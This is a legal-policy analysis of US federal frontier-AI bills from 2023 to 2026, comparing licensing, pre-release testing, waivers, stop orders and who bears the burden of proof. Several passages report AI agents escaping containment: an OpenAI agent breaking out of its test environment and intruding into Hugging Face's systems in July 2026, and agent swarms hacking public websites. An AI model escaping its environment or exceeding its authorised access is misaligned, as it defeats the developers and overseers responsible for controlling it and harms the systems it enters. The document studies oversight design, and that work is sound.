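These questions help a reader judge whether a framework duty could hold up a release:

- Does the statute require the developer to comply with its framework, or only to publish one? California, New York and Illinois all require compliance.
- Does the framework promise that the company "will not" deploy a model under stated conditions? Words such as "aim", "consider" and "expect" rarely bind.
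- Could an outsider tell from the test results whether the model has reached the threshold? OpenAI had no definitive test for the autonomy on which its reading depended.
- Who can waive the promise? A waiver that the chief executive can grant alone offers little protection, especially if nobody has to publish it.
- When does a change to the framework take effect? If it applies immediately, the company can remove the limit just before a release.
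- Does anyone outside the company see the evidence before the release? A yearly audit usually comes too late to stop one.
- Can a court order the company to withdraw the model, or only to pay?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the developer can release the model without breaking its framework duty, however dangerous the tests show the model to be.

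## Requiring a government test or licence first: federal bills from 2023 to 2026

A developer that writes its own safety framework also chooses its own limits. Since 2023, members of Congress have made five proposals to involve the federal government before a model is released, through a licence, a test or a review, but Congress has enacted none of them. The proposals differ most in whether a company could still release a model that did badly in its tests.

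### The Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. He also proposed specific tests that models would have to pass before deployment, with independent experts checking the results. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was the subcommittee's senior Republican.

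That September, the two senators published a short framework for legislation. The licensing paragraph, in the version released by Senator Blumenthal's office, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a general-purpose model. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold in later bills, so the framework would have covered weaker models than those bills would.

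To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share enforcement with it.

This wording licenses the company rather than each model. The company would have to test its models, but the paragraph does not require them to pass. If a model did badly in testing, a licensed company could still release it and keep its licence, unless the oversight body decided that the release showed a failure of risk management. Altman's proposal was stricter on this point because it required the model itself to pass.

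An agency that licenses companies does not have to examine every model, so companies do not have to wait for a review of each release. But withdrawing a licence could close a whole business, and officials would probably hesitate to do that over one doubtful release. A bill that uses this design should also let the agency do something less drastic, such as suspending the licence for a single model.

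The framework never became a bill in that form. Altman also changed his mind, and in May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Four months later, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced S. 2938, which included a testing programme but no licensing requirement.

### S. 5616: a review the government may skip

Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced S. 5616 on December 19, 2024, with two Democrats, another Republican and an independent. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. An under secretary, whom the Senate would have to confirm, would run it. The procedure before a release had five steps:

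1. The office designs a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, with a rubric for judging the results.
2. The developer runs the test on its own model, sends in the results and notifies the office in writing that it wants to deploy.
3. The under secretary may open a review, which must end within 90 days of accepting the notice.
4. If the review finds "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the under secretary may prohibit deployment, and must tell the developer within five days of completing the review.
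5. The developer can send more material and obtain a second review, or appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Each route has its own 90-day limit.

The word "may" in the third and fourth steps lets the office ignore a notice, or allow a model's release even after finding that the risks are too high. The bill's ban applies only to a model that the under secretary has prohibited, so the developer can release its model if the office does not respond.

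The bill did not expressly require the developer to wait for the review either. A company could argue that it was free to release its model the day after filing its notice, since nobody had yet prohibited the model. The bill allowed but did not require the Commerce Secretary to make rules on the timing of notices, which could have closed this gap.

Merger law handles the same problem better. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then usually wait 30 days, after which they may proceed if they hear nothing. S. 5616 also requires notice and treats silence as consent, but it has no waiting period. If a model has open weights, a prohibition issued after release would be too late, because people could already have downloaded them.

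A cautious company would probably have waited anyway. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. A developer that skipped the test and released an unreviewed model did not face that prison term, but it risked a civil fine of up to $1 million a day, and the US Attorney General could ask a court for other relief.

The 90-day limit also has two gaps. The period starts only when the under secretary accepts the notice, and the bill sets no deadline for accepting it. The bill also sets no consequence for finishing the review late, so the under secretary could probably still prohibit a model on day 120. If regulations had made developers wait for the review to end, these gaps could have led to long delays.

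### The standard in S. 5616

The test was to measure how far a model raised risks above a baseline, which the bill defined as a person's ability to create a threat without access to any covered frontier model. For example, suppose 5% of novices can plan a chemical attack with ordinary sources, 25% can do it with a model already on the market, and 26% can do it with the new model. The new model adds 21 percentage points of risk over the bill's baseline, but only one over the model already on the market.

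The bill's choice prevents a race to the bottom in which each developer excuses its model by pointing to a rival's. But it also means the office might block a model that adds almost nothing to the danger. A sensible compromise would be to keep the baseline but let the office consider comparable models when it decides whether to prohibit a release.

The definition also leaves open whether the "person" is a novice or a trained chemist. A model might help novices a lot but experts hardly at all, so two testers could both follow the bill and reach opposite results. A drafter should specify the person's expertise as well as the comparison.

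The under secretary could not require the test to cover anything beyond weapons and cyber risks, so the office could not have prohibited a model solely because it tended to escape its developer's control. This omission looks serious after the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026, though in 2024 it may have seemed a reasonable way to keep the bill narrow.

The bill would have authorised $50 million for the office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. Other agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each have lent it at least one employee for a year or more.

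Romney did not stand for re-election in 2024, and he introduced the bill fifteen days before that Congress ended. It lapsed in the Senate Commerce Committee on January 3, 2025. A bill of this size could not have passed over the Christmas holidays, so its failure is poor evidence of what senators thought of the idea.

### S. 2938: taking part is enough

Section 4(b) of S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of September 2025, bars a person from deploying a covered system "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)". Subsection (a) requires only that the developer participate in the Energy Department's testing programme and hand over any material that the Energy Secretary requests and needs for the programme. Neither duty depends on how the model performs. Some news reports have described the bill as requiring federal approval or proof that a model meets safety criteria, but the text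 requires neither.

A developer that joins the programme and supplies its model's weights could still release the model without breaking the act, even the day after the testers send it a formal report that the model can help attackers shut down a power grid.

Other parts of the bill confirm this reading. Under the U.S. Senate text, the programme's purpose is to supply Congress with evidence. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations including certification procedures and licensing requirements. Congress would not need advice on how to license models if the bill already did so. The Secretary would also have to develop options for managing AI that exceeds human abilities across most tasks, including possible nationalisation.

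S. 2938 would still set a condition on release, but one concerning access to information rather than safety. The Department could ask for source code, training data, weights and details of the training, and a company that refused could not lawfully deploy its model. A developer that fears a leak of its weights might be able to keep them from the government only by keeping the model off the market.

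The bill does not define "participate". Because the programme must "offer" testing, a developer could argue that it participates by joining and making its model available. The Department could reply that a company that releases a model halfway through the tests is not participating. The developer has the better argument, since the bill sets no time limit for testing and the Department's reading would let the Department delay a release indefinitely. But few companies would risk a fine of at least $1 million a day by relying on that argument, so most would probably wait for the tests to finish.

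The timing of the ban is also flawed. The bill has no separate start date, so the ban would apply from enactment, but the Secretary would have 90 days to set up the programme. Read literally, the bill would make it unlawful to provide any covered model to the public until the programme existed, because no developer could participate before then. A court would probably avoid such an odd result. The programme also ends after seven years unless Congress renews it, but the ban has no end date. A drafter can fix both problems by making the ban apply only while the programme is open to developers.

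### Why adding a pass mark would not be enough

Adding a requirement that models pass the tests would not turn S. 2938 into a workable licensing law, because the bill describes the risks for testing far too broadly. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when a user asks for 200. The programme would also measure the likelihood that a system will significantly erode civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, which a very useful but otherwise harmless model might do.

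These definitions do little harm in a programme that collects data, where it is better to record too much than too little. But they would let the Department block almost any model if they became grounds for refusing a release. To require approval before release, a drafter would need a shorter list of dangers, a threshold for each, and a sentence such as "No person may deploy an advanced artificial intelligence system until the Secretary has found in writing that it meets the standards issued under this Act."

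The tests would be classified. The developer would receive the report on its model, but the bill does not require the Department to publish any of it. The bill calls for independent outside assessments only "to the extent feasible", and these would be classified too. Customers might therefore know that a model had undergone federal testing without knowing that it had done badly, and take the testing as a sign of safety. Even a one-line public summary of each result would reduce this danger.

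### The push for a vote in September 2026

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee. At the time, some industry leaders wanted milder federal rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not endorse the bill, but Biometric Update reported in October 2025 that he was urging Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and risk plans before release.

A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed the leaders of Congress in a letter to hold a vote. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, links to the text of S. 2938, so the senators were still promoting the original bill rather than a successor. They cited AI agent swarms that had hacked into public websites, and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." The week before, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had spoken publicly about existential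 risks from their companies' products.

The day after Solender's report, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to the Senate's leaders with their minimum demands. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, and they wanted independent evaluators to examine models before both internal and external deployment. S. 2938 would have made testing mandatory, but it would have left most of their demands unmet because it sets no standards and does not cover internal use.

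The vote did not take place in September. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and the House was about to leave for a six-week recess lasting until after the November elections. According to Solender, Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before then and warned against smothering American innovation, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also cited Trump's opposition and the lack of consensus.

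*Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the elections as "essentially shut" by September 16. Later that month, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that bipartisan Senate negotiations had stalled. On September 30, Hawley used a hearing to promote a different measure, a forthcoming bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, Roll Call, 2026).

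None of these reports attributes the failure of S. 2938 to its design. Johnson and Trump opposed heavy regulation in general, and the bill is already one of the lighter proposals, so a lighter version would probably not have gained their support.

### Cantwell's principles

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for AI legislation on October 7, 2026. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, write federal safety standards. Under her principles, developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit has confirmed that it meets those standards.

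The standards would cover cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, as S. 5616 would have done. They would also cover loss of human control, AI that improves itself and agents that escape secure test environments. Cantwell wants NIST to update the standards regularly and to write specialised ones for open-source models.

The principles would still have to be turned into bill text, and they leave some of the hardest choices to whoever drafts it. NIST does not normally regulate companies, so the law would have to give enforcement to another body or change NIST's role. Auditors also cannot confirm that a model meets standards that do not yet exist, so a ban that started immediately could stop every release until NIST had finished writing them, which might take a year or more. A workable bill would start the ban on a fixed date after the first standards appear and set a deadline for NIST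 to issue them.

Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January 2027. Cantwell, the ranking member of the committee that received both S. 5616 and S. 2938, would then normally become its chair. Her principles may therefore influence the next Senate bill more than either of those bills does.

### The MONITOR Act: no release without approval

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. His news release, carried by Targeted News Service, described the bill as oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had failed to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake. He liked the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted the law to require every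 company to have them.

Of the five proposals, MONITOR comes closest to an ordinary licence for each model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations carried out by IVOs, and a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. As an example of that practice, the Center for American Progress cites the administration's approval of a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in July.

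Under a rule that requires approval, a developer cannot release a model if the regulator does not respond, whereas under S. 5616 it can. The exception would be a clause that treats a model as approved once a deadline has passed. Hashim and colleagues mention neither a deadline nor such a clause, but the clause is the first thing to look for in the bill, because it would make a strict licence work much more like S. 5616.

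Their comparison suggests that the regulator would judge models against binding federal standards, since they single out the revised FRONTIER Act as having none. They also say the government could block dangerous models, so an IVO's favourable report would probably not be final. The bill should spell out what happens when an IVO's finding is disputed. If an IVO passes a model that worries the regulator, the regulator should be able to refuse it and explain why. A developer whose model fails needs a way to challenge the finding, or one private company could keep another off the market.

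Schiff introduced MONITOR with no Republican sponsor and only a month left in the Congress, so he will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in January. Like the two other serious bills of late 2026, it would leave stronger state laws in place.

### The SAFE AI Act: evaluators inside the company

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act draft are Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three bills and the only bipartisan one.

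Besides the tests by government evaluators inside the company, the draft would require models to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could also block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This power would be useful when a model has a danger that the standards did not foresee. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says violations would carry civil penalties, and the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

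Explaining the bill, Maloy said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. That would be a fairly modest rule about release, but the draft also covers internal use, when a model may already be writing the company's code or helping to train the next model.

An evaluator who works at the company has some advantages over an office that reviews a file the company sends. The evaluator can see early test results, question the engineers who ran the tests, and start work before the company has set a launch date. This should shorten delays. The main risk is that evaluators grow close to the company's staff or hope to be hired there. Congress could limit this risk by rotating evaluators between companies and barring them from taking jobs at those companies for a few years afterward.

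The arrangement also needs many skilled people. Five developers had testing agreements with CAISI in mid-2026, and a team of ten for each would take 50 evaluators. That is as many people as S. 5616 allowed its whole office to hire outside the normal rules.

A bill that requires testing before internal deployment must define internal deployment. Engineers use unfinished versions of a model throughout its training, so a rule that covered every internal use would stop them from building it. A drafter could require testing before staff first use the model for work other than developing and testing that same model. The requirement would then apply to using the model to write software for the rest of the company, but not to checking whether its latest training run had worked.

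### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to address the speed of AI development directly. CAISI could make a company set bounds on how fast its models' capabilities, or the inputs to their development, may grow, and then keep within them. It could also require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

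A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities. If a company promised to increase its training computation no more than threefold in a year, an evaluator could check its data centre records. But better methods might make the next model far more capable with the same computation. A limit on capabilities would address the actual danger directly, but it needs a reliable scale. Once scores on a test have risen from 50% to 95%, there is too little room left to tell whether the next model has improved by a little or a lot.

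The company would apparently propose the bounds itself, a weakness similar to that of safety frameworks under state law. How strict the bounds were would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject any that were too loose. They would also differ from a release condition, because a company could break them while developing a model it never released.

### The 18-month delay

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after enactment, but most of the draft's measures would not begin until 18 months after enactment. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing.

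Some delay is unavoidable, since the government would have to write standards, recruit evaluators and get them security clearances. S. 5616 allowed a year to design its test. S. 2938 allowed only 90 days to set up its programme, but it did not require anyone to write standards.

Congress could shorten the delay by phasing in the scheme. Evaluators could start working inside the companies after six months and report what they find, even without power to refuse a release. Their reports would help the government write better standards, which could become binding later. Companies would also learn what the tests involve before a bad result could hold up a product.

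The draft may change again before anyone introduces it, and the sponsors will probably have to do that in the new Congress.

### How the designs compare

The table compares the main features of the five proposals. The entries for MONITOR and the SAFE AI Act are based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | What the developer needs first | Who tests the model | Who can refuse, and why | Effect of silence |
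|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 framework | A company licence | The developer | Independent body, if the company's safety programmes fall short | No licence |
| S. 5616 | Its own test results and a notice | The developer | Commerce under secretary, for poorly mitigated weapons or cyber risks | Release is lawful |
| S. 2938 | Participation, and any material requested | Energy Department | Nobody, on grounds of risk | Release is probably lawful |
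| MONITOR Act | Approval for the model | An IVO | Commerce regulator, for danger | Release is probably unlawful |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing, and compliance with federal standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary, for unacceptable danger | Probably depends on whether testing is finished |

Commerce is the most common choice of agency, and CAISI's existing agreements with developers give it an advantage. But the department also promotes American business, so its leaders may be reluctant to hold back a profitable product. The Energy Department oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories and can better judge whether a model reveals weapons secrets, but it has less reason to know about ordinary software or consumer products. A good arrangement would have Commerce make the decision and Energy run the weapons tests. S. 5616 took roughly this approach when it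 required the two departments to coordinate.

Each possible tester has a drawback. A developer knows its own model best but has the most to gain from a good result. Government evaluators have no product to sell, but there may be too few of them. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) can add staff quickly, but if developers choose and pay them, lenient IVOs will attract more customers than strict ones. The regulator could avoid this by assigning an IVO to each model and collecting the fee itself.

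Choosing between classified and public standards is easier if the standard and the test questions have different rules. A developer needs to know in advance what result would block its release, but it does not need to see the questions. It could use them to train the model to pass, and they might help someone build a weapon. The law should therefore require the pass mark to be public and the weapons questions to be kept secret.

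### What should happen if the agency does not answer

Whether an agency's failure to respond allows or blocks a release matters most when the agency is short of staff. Suppose it has three teams, each of which takes 60 days per review, so it can complete about 18 reviews a year. If developers submit 30 models in a year, 12 will go unreviewed. Those 12 could go on sale under S. 5616, but a licensing law would make them wait. The three teams would need another 240 days to clear the backlog, and more applications would arrive in that time.

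OpenAI's 2026 proposal for federal rules has a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the proposal would require a CAISI test before release but let the developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI could not block a release even if it finished the test on time. The Institute concludes that the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

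If an agency's failure to respond blocks a release, developers have a reason to support proper funding for the agency, since its delays hold up their products. But a hostile or badly run agency can also stop a harmless product without giving a reason that a court could examine. If the release can go ahead when the agency doesn't respond, an administration that disliked the law could defeat it by leaving the office unstaffed.

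The better solution is to have the test results determine whether a developer may deploy a model when the Office does not respond. A statute could provide: "A developer may not deploy a covered model until 90 days after filing complete test results, unless the Office approves it sooner. If the results exceed a danger threshold set under this Act, the developer may not deploy the model until the Office approves it in writing." Most models would then wait at most 90 days after filing, and only those with results above the threshold would need approval. Someone other than the developer would have to run the tests, because a developer could otherwise get the easier rule by testing its model badly.

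## Allowing release unless the government stops it

Several federal proposals of 2026 would let a release go ahead unless an official or a court issues a stop order. This avoids delaying models that turn out to be harmless, as would happen if every release had to wait for the government. Of these proposals, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, sets out the procedure in the most detail.

### Who has to prove what, and who pays for the wait

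A developer that needs prior approval has to show that its model is safe enough, and it loses sales until the regulator agrees. With a stop order, the burden of proof falls on the government instead, so the public bears the risk while officials gather evidence that the model is dangerous.

Suppose developers finish 50 models, one of them dangerous, and a review takes 60 days. Prior approval would delay the 49 harmless models by a total of 2,940 days, which would cost $2.94 billion if each day of delay cost $1 million. A stop order would not delay those models, but people might use the dangerous one for 30 days before the government halted it. On these figures, prior approval is better only if 30 days of access would cause more than $2.94 billion of expected harm. If the developer has published the model's weights, a stop order would not end access, which makes the case for prior approval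 much stronger.

### How the power to block a model grew

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 relied on IVOs to audit whether developers complied with the act and to assess whether they controlled catastrophic risks well enough. The Future of Privacy Forum also notes a voluntary federal programme for testing models. But no section heading in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) mentions an emergency order or any other power to halt a model, so an IVO could apparently have reported that a model was dangerous without anyone having the power to stop it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety but thought its effect on state law made it harmful overall.

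The sponsors took the frontier provisions out of the draft and introduced them on July 23 as H.R. 9925. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of the same broader framework. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, internal use or deployment of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The sponsors also widened the definition of catastrophic risk to include helping someone make a cyber weapon. The June definition covered cyberattacks only when the model acted without meaningful human oversight.

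H.R. 9925 omits a useful section of the draft that protected whistleblowers from retaliation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. This is slightly overstated, since any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident. But an employee would have no such channel for reporting a hidden danger that had not yet caused an incident, which is when a stop order would do the most good.

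The bill did not reach a vote in the House that summer. According to Kelley, Representative Subramanyam wanted a committee to take it up in September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

On November 19, Representative Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues write that the revised bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, rely on IVOs to evaluate models, and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Obernolte, who led the July bill, is not formally a sponsor of the new one, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

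Hashim and colleagues do not mention a requirement that the danger be imminent. This is the first thing to check when comparing the two texts, because without that requirement the government could act much earlier. The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might not know which test result would lead the government to block its model, and the government would have to argue each case from scratch.

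### What the IVOs do in H.R. 9925

Only very large developers would have to hire an IVO. The IVO would see unredacted records, interview staff and report at least every six months on whether the company was controlling catastrophic risks adequately. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the company and the Commerce Department.

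The bill does not require an IVO to assess each model before its release, so a company could release an unassessed model between reports. The bill lets the under secretary who supervises the IVOs order an extra assessment at any time, and the under secretary could use that power to have a particular model assessed before its release.

The developer would choose and pay its IVO, which would put pressure on the IVO to be lenient. The bill partly offsets this by requiring the under secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company ignored. But the bill would protect IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

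The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether private assessors are needed at all. In its discussion of a similar proposal from OpenAI, it points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The argument is strong now but would weaken if the number of frontier developers grew.

Either route needs a capable office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the under secretary in a single line of its definitions, though the under secretary would have to write the rules for safety frameworks and license the IVOs. The bill authorises no money for the office beyond fees to cover the cost of registering developers.

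### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

An IVO would judge a developer by whether it had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives text defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. The June draft had the same test. In simple terms, a model passes if

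expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of the loss

Suppose a model will probably produce $50 billion of benefits and has a 1 in 100 chance of enabling an attack that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if the company could halve the risk with a $5 million filter and chose not to.

The result would be the opposite under Learned Hand's test of reasonable care, because spending $5 million would avoid $5 billion of expected loss. The bill's benchmark is therefore weakest for the most useful models, whose large benefits can offset risks that would be cheap to remove. A drafter could add that a model fails if its developer has left out any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent.

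The definition also doesn't specify whose benefits count or what to compare them with. If a rival's model already provides $49 billion of the same benefits, releasing the new one adds only $1 billion, much less than its expected loss. An IVO would pass the model if it counted total benefits but fail it if it counted only the added benefits.

An IVO must refer a model to the Secretary only if the model fails the benefits test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary needs to find only the imminent catastrophic risk, and so could stop a model whose benefits outweigh its dangers.

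### How an order works

H.R. 9925 calls its stop orders emergency orders. The usual procedure would have six steps:

1. An IVO determines that a model fails the benefits test and poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem or object. The Secretary may skip this step if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing.
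3. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately and lasts up to 45 days. A preliminary determination is enough, and the order does not have to wait for a technical assessment.
4. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
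5. The Secretary may issue a final order, with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.
6. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

The Secretary could also start at the second step without a referral, which is how an order would apply to developers too small to need an IVO.

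The Secretary's order could block all use of a model, block only certain users, purposes or ways of gaining access, or allow use only with specified safeguards. For example, if a model was dangerous mainly because it could write attack software, the order could limit that ability to approved security firms. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it.

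The Secretary's burden of proof is lighter than it sounds. The bill does not define "adequate evidence", and the Secretary, or a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary, would decide whether the evidence was adequate. A court could overturn a final order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, so the developer would effectively have to show that the Secretary had acted unreasonably, not merely that the Secretary was wrong.

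Unless a final order followed, courts could review a provisional order only on claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. A Secretary who disliked a company could halt its new model for 45 days, then let the order lapse without having to defend it in court. The bill limits this by forbidding a second provisional order on substantially the same facts and by requiring the Secretary to send each order to Congress within three days. Those limits would discourage repeated abuse, but a company could still lose its lead over a rival during a single 45-day halt.

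Delay at the hearing stage would help the developer. If the developer asked for a hearing and the Secretary did not decide in time, the Secretary could not issue a final order, and the provisional order would lapse after 45 days. The model could then go back on sale even if nobody had shown it was safe.

The definition of "imminent" could cause the most litigation. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a huge harm. A model could therefore pose an imminent risk even if nobody expected an attack for years. The government would favour this reading because it makes orders easier to justify. A developer would answer that it makes the word "imminent" meaningless. Drafters should specify whether the catastrophe must be close or whether it is enough that the model could be misused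 now. The second test is better because the government will rarely know when an attacker plans to act.

Section 8 would also be the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official tried to do so in any other way, the developer could sue.

### A dangerous result ten days before launch

Suppose a very large developer plans to launch a model on day 10. On day 0, its own testers find that the model can break into hospital networks and shut them down without human help. The table shows a case in which the developer's IVO works quickly and the Secretary acts soon after the referral.

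| Day | What happens under H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|
| 0 | The testers record the result. The company does not have to report it to the government, because a bad test result is not a critical safety incident. |
| 3 | The IVO reads the test records and determines that the model fails the benefits test and poses an imminent catastrophic risk. |
| 6 | The IVO's 72 hours end, and it refers the matter to the Secretary. |
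| 7 | The Secretary notifies the company and gives it one day to fix the problem or object. |
| 8 | The Secretary serves a provisional order against deployment. |
| 10 | The company cannot launch as planned. |
| 18 | The company's time to ask for a hearing ends. |
| 48 | The Secretary must have decided by now if the company asked for a hearing on day 18. |
| 53 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order. |
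| 143 | A final order issued on day 53 lapses unless the Secretary renews it. |

The company could speed this up by asking for a hearing on day 9. The Secretary would have to decide by day 39, and the provisional order would lapse by day 46 unless a final order replaced it. The company could also add safeguards and ask the Secretary to lift the order.

The table shows a good outcome, with two days to spare. If the IVO had needed eight days to reach its conclusion, it would have had until day 11, the day after the launch, to refer the matter. A company with $700 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending would have no IVO. The government might first learn of the danger on launch day from the company's transparency report, which must include the results of its risk assessments but may contain redactions.

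Under a prior-approval rule, the company could not launch on day 10 without permission, so a slow review would delay the launch.

### An agency order or a court order

Roll Call reported that under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would order shutdowns and AI companies would need a "kill switch". Requiring the switch in advance is sensible, since an order does little if the company has no quick way to carry it out. But a full shutdown is a blunt remedy for a model that hospitals or power companies depend on, and H.R. 9925's partial restrictions would often be better.

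Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce his own kill switch bill on September 16, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senators did not expect it or the other AI bills then under discussion to advance soon.

Senate negotiators from both parties were working on a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, which would legally require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that they might introduce it the following week, but the talks stalled later that month. The combination is a good one because a stop order works only if an official notices the danger, and a duty of care gives the company its own reason to look for it.

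In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would also have let evaluators work without a licence, and that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress.

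H.R. 9925 would let the Secretary stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, while Anthropic's bill would let the model stay on the market until the government had persuaded a judge. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day, but a judge with so little time to understand a technical dispute may well be unsure who is right. The government would then lose, because it would have the burden of proof.

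The main weakness of H.R. 9925's provisional orders is that a Secretary could issue them for political reasons, and the court requirement would protect companies from that. A compromise would let the Secretary halt a model for 14 days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Two weeks is enough time to prepare a proper case, and the government could still act on the day it learned of the danger.

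### Does a stop order come too late?

The most serious criticism of stop orders is that the government usually learns of a danger after the developer does, and sometimes after the public. After OpenAI's agent escaped its test environment in July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems on July 16 without knowing whose agent was responsible, and OpenAI announced its role on July 21, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). An order under H.R. 9925 must name the developer and the model, and for those five days the Secretary could not have identified either from the public record.

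The incident also supports the bill's broad scope. The agent was still being evaluated, so a rule covering only deployment would not have applied. H.R. 9925 would have let the Secretary halt the tests or require OpenAI to turn on the safeguards it had intentionally left off.

Supporters of stop orders can reply that prior approval makes every developer wait because of what one model might do, while an order targets only a model that the government has reason to think dangerous. They can add that tests before release miss some dangers, so the government needs a way to stop a model that passed. This is a good reply for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can cut off access. If the Secretary acts on the third day after launch, the harm is limited to what people did with the model in those three days.

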